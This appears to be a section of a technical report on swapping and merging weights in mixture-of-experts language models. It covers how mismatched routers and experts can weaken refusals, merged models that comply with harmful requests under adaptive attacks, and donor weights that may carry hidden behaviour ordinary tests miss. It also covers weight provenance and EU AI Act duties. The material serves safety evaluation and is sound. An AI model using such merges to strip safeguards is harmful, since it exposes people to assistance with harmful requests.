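If safety depends on matching routers with experts, a swap can produce a model that is less safe than either parent. Suppose a layer has two experts and runs one. In the recipient, expert 1 handles a certain harmful request safely and expert 2 doesn't, but the router has learned to choose expert 1. In the donor, the roles are reversed. Swapping the experts while keeping the recipient's router gives this result:

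| Model | Expert selected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Its own expert 1 | Safe |
| Donor | Its own expert 2 | Safe |
| Recipient with the donor's experts | The donor's expert 1 | Unsafe |

In a real model, several experts in each of many layers contribute to the answer, so a mismatch would more often weaken a safeguard than remove it. The risk would also be lower for sibling models whose routers have barely changed since pretraining. The example still gives a reason to move the routers along with a complete bank of experts, or at least to test the model with and without the routers moved.

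Router calibration might not correct the mismatch. HARC, for example, fits a merged router to sample text on mathematics and code, which contains few requests that the source models would refuse, so its equations give almost no weight to how the router handles them. A developer could add such requests to the sample text. Pruning methods that rank experts on sample text probably need the same precaution.

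### Carrying safety into other languages

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tried to add safety to a model by swapping parts between fine-tuned copies of a dense model. They fine-tuned one copy on 2,000 English safety examples, and other copies on 70,000 to 80,000 examples of Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They then combined the safety-tuned copy with each language-tuned copy without further training.

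Their method chooses a source for each attention or feed-forward module *m* by how much fine-tuning changed it:

$$n_m = \frac{\|W_m^{\text{tuned}} - W_m^{\text{base}}\|}{\|W_m^{\text{base}}\|}, \qquad p_m = \frac{n_m}{\sum_j n_j}, \qquad d_m = p_m^{\text{safety}} - p_m^{\text{language}}$$

The combined model takes the safety model's module if *d* is above 0.001, the language model's if *d* is below −0.001, and a plain average of the two otherwise, so the result is partly a transplant and partly a merge. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses in the four languages, as judged by Qwen3Guard, a model built for this purpose.

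| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Language training only | 37.8 | 32.3 |
| English safety training only | 16.0 | 21.6 |
| One model trained on both | 26.0 | 25.8 |
| Swap by module | 19.3 | 21.8 |
| Swap by whole layer | 18.7 | 21.5 |

On Llama, swapping cut unsafe responses by about half compared with the language-trained models, and it did better than training one model on both language and safety data. On Qwen, it only reversed the loss of safety caused by language training. English safety training had hardly made the Qwen model safer in these languages, so there was little extra safety to transfer.

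The language models also had little skill to preserve. On Llama, their average scores were lower than the original model's on two of the three general tests. A developer could therefore have used the English safety model alone and had fewer unsafe responses, with slightly lower general scores.

Measuring safety in these languages is difficult. A second judge, based on Gemma 3, classified 55.9% of the original Llama model's Swahili responses as unsafe, while Qwen3Guard classified 14.7% as unsafe. Shin and Hwang had people label 50 Swahili responses, and those labels matched the Gemma judge's on 64% of them and Qwen3Guard's on 70%.

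### Safety scores for assembled mixture-of-experts models

BAR is one of the few assembled mixture-of-experts models with published safety scores. Morrison and colleagues averaged five sets of tests, which include both plain harmful requests and disguised ones:

| Model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Initial dense model | 51.3 |
| Anchor with the mathematics expert only, trained on mathematical examples | 43.2 |
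| The same, with general examples mixed in | 72.7 |
| BAR without the safety expert | 74.9 |
| BAR with the safety expert | 94.0 |
| Anchor with the safety expert only | 94.6 |

The safety expert kept nearly all of its effect when it was combined with the others. Replacing the mathematics or code expert with a better one then changed the safety score by about a point at most. The general examples account for most of the rise from 51.3 to 74.9. An expert trained only on its own subject can lower safety, as the mathematics expert did.

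BAR also relies less on its router for safety than for other skills. With only one expert running per token, it still scored 86.5 on safety, although its mathematics score collapsed. Harmful requests may be easy for the router to recognise, or every expert may have learned to refuse them. It's unlikely that the model only seemed safe because it was too damaged to give useful answers, since the average of whole models was nearly useless and scored only 9.1 on safety.

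These results come from a model assembled from trained routers and experts built to fit together. If safety is kept in one expert, deleting that expert, as FlexOlmo allows a data owner to request, removes much of the safeguard.

For the Chimera, no published refusal tests seem to exist as of December 2026.

TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025) addresses the first Chimera's limitations and risks by referring users to guidelines that Microsoft wrote for another DeepSeek-based model, MAI-DS-R1. Those guidelines can't cover anything that arises from combining R1's experts with V3-0324's routers. The release note for its successor, R1T2, describes that model as "generally well-behaved", which is TNG's impression and not a test result.

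### Why tests of the parents aren't enough

When dense models are merged, the combined model's safety can differ greatly from what simple tests suggest. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models from three base models, two added skills, four merging methods and five mixing strengths. They measured how often each complied with a set of 400 harmful requests.

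Adding a mathematics skill didn't raise compliance in Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 20% and 17%. In Mistral-7B, which started at 48%, the same kind of merge raised it to between 51% and 65%. The merging method made little difference compared with the base model and the added weights.

Qwen and Llama looked equally safe until the researchers used attacks that go beyond a single fixed request. Under one such attack, the mathematics merges that had seemed safe complied with 66% to 76% of harmful requests on Qwen and 22% to 24% on Llama. The original Qwen was also vulnerable under attack, so the merges had inherited the weakness. Testing the parents under attack would therefore have revealed the difference that their ordinary refusal scores missed.

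A merged model can also keep its refusals but lose a skill. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* describes merging a model trained to refuse with one trained to classify.

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) reports that merging preserved refusals but lost most of the classification skill. It attributes this to refusal training having changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as classification training did. A developer who tested only refusals would consider such a merge a success.

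*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) concludes that a blend of an instruction-tuned model and its own base model is always at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. As the base model's share of the blend grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat.

The measurements fit that conclusion, but nothing guarantees it. A blend might follow instructions almost as well as the tuned model while refusing as rarely as the base model, which would make it more useful for causing harm than either model. The argument also doesn't extend to a swap between two models fine-tuned from the same base, where neither is the other's base.

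Testers should therefore give the same requests to the assembled model and both its parents. These should include harmful requests, harmless ones that resemble them, and attacks that adapt to the model's answers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends combining benchmarks with adversarial testing. Running the assembled model with each parent's routers would also show whether its safety depends on the routing.

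Donated weights can also carry hidden behaviour that ordinary tests don't trigger, so it matters who trained the donor.

### Tracing where the weights came from

The simplest record of an assembled model's origins is a list with one line per tensor, giving the source model, its version and a checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents). A single rule covers nearly every tensor in the first Chimera, but R1T2 needs a full list.

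When the parents are public, anyone can reconstruct much of this record by comparing files. A transplanted tensor matches one parent exactly. A weighted average of two parents, *A* and *B*, lies on the straight line between them, and its position on that line gives *B*'s share:

$$\lambda = \frac{\langle W - A,\; B - A\rangle}{\|B - A\|^2}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding weights and adding the products. If a weight is 0.10 in *A*, 0.20 in *B* and 0.13 in the child, *B*'s share is 0.3. The same share should fit every weight in the tensor, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the child has another parent, went through further training or came from a different merging formula.

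Converting a model to another number format changes every checksum, so a comparison then has to use the reconstructed weights. Rotating the residual stream or reordering neurons would hide a copied expert from a direct comparison, but neither changes the singular values of the expert's matrices, which describe how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A close match in these values would therefore be strong evidence of copying. If the donor is private, users have nothing to compare with and depend on the developer's own record.

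### Licences

An assembled model has to comply with the licence of every model that contributed weights. This is easy for R1T2, which TNG released under the MIT licence. That licence allows commercial use and modification as long as copies keep the copyright and licence notice. Combining a donor licensed only for non-commercial use with an MIT-licensed recipient would be harder, because the MIT licence doesn't remove the donor's restriction.

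Training data can add licence conditions. Shin and Hwang's safety data has an MIT licence, but one of their Swahili datasets allows only non-commercial use. Whether such a restriction extends to a model trained on the data is a separate legal question, and it also arises for anyone who copies modules from that model. This is another reason to record each donor's training data as well as its name.

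### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, they must also test for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. Someone who assembles a model from existing weights may or may not count as a provider.

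The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover people who modify existing models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the modifier only has to document the changes and any new training data.

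A swap uses almost no compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a standard estimate is six operations per active weight and token:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

A third of that is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Averaging two models of 671 billion weights takes about three operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹² in total, roughly two trillionths of the threshold. Copying weights takes no arithmetic. A swap also falls far below the fixed thresholds that the guidelines set for cases where the original compute is unknown. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

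The result could be different if the donor's training counted as part of the modification, because R1's experts took far more computation to produce than to copy. The Commission's FAQ has no rule for weights that somebody else has already trained. For sibling models, it would also be unclear how to treat the pretraining they share.

Compute may also not be the only test. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the main criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the one-third figure is only a rule of thumb. TNG's swap is a closer case by that standard, since it made V3-0324 clearly better at competition mathematics. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission intends to assess each case individually.

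The rule of thumb makes sense for fine-tuning, where large changes usually take a lot of computation. It fits swaps badly, because they can change a model's abilities and safeguards with almost no computation. A test based on measured changes in behaviour would cover swaps better, though it would be harder to apply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the Commission may revise its approach as the technology and the market develop.

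The compute threshold also applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original provider develops a model further, that work is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it takes. If DeepSeek had built the Chimera from its own two models, its existing duties would probably have covered the result. TNG built it instead, without DeepSeek's involvement, and under the compute test alone TNG has no duties as a provider.

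In practice, some of the responsibility has passed to users. VentureBeat's *Holy smokes! A new 200% faster DeepSeek R1-0528 variant appears* reports that TNG advised European users of R1T2 to check whether their use complied with the AI Act, and to consider stopping by 2 August 2025 if it didn't. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Both Chimeras came out before providers' duties took effect in August 2025, so even if TNG counts as their provider, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply.
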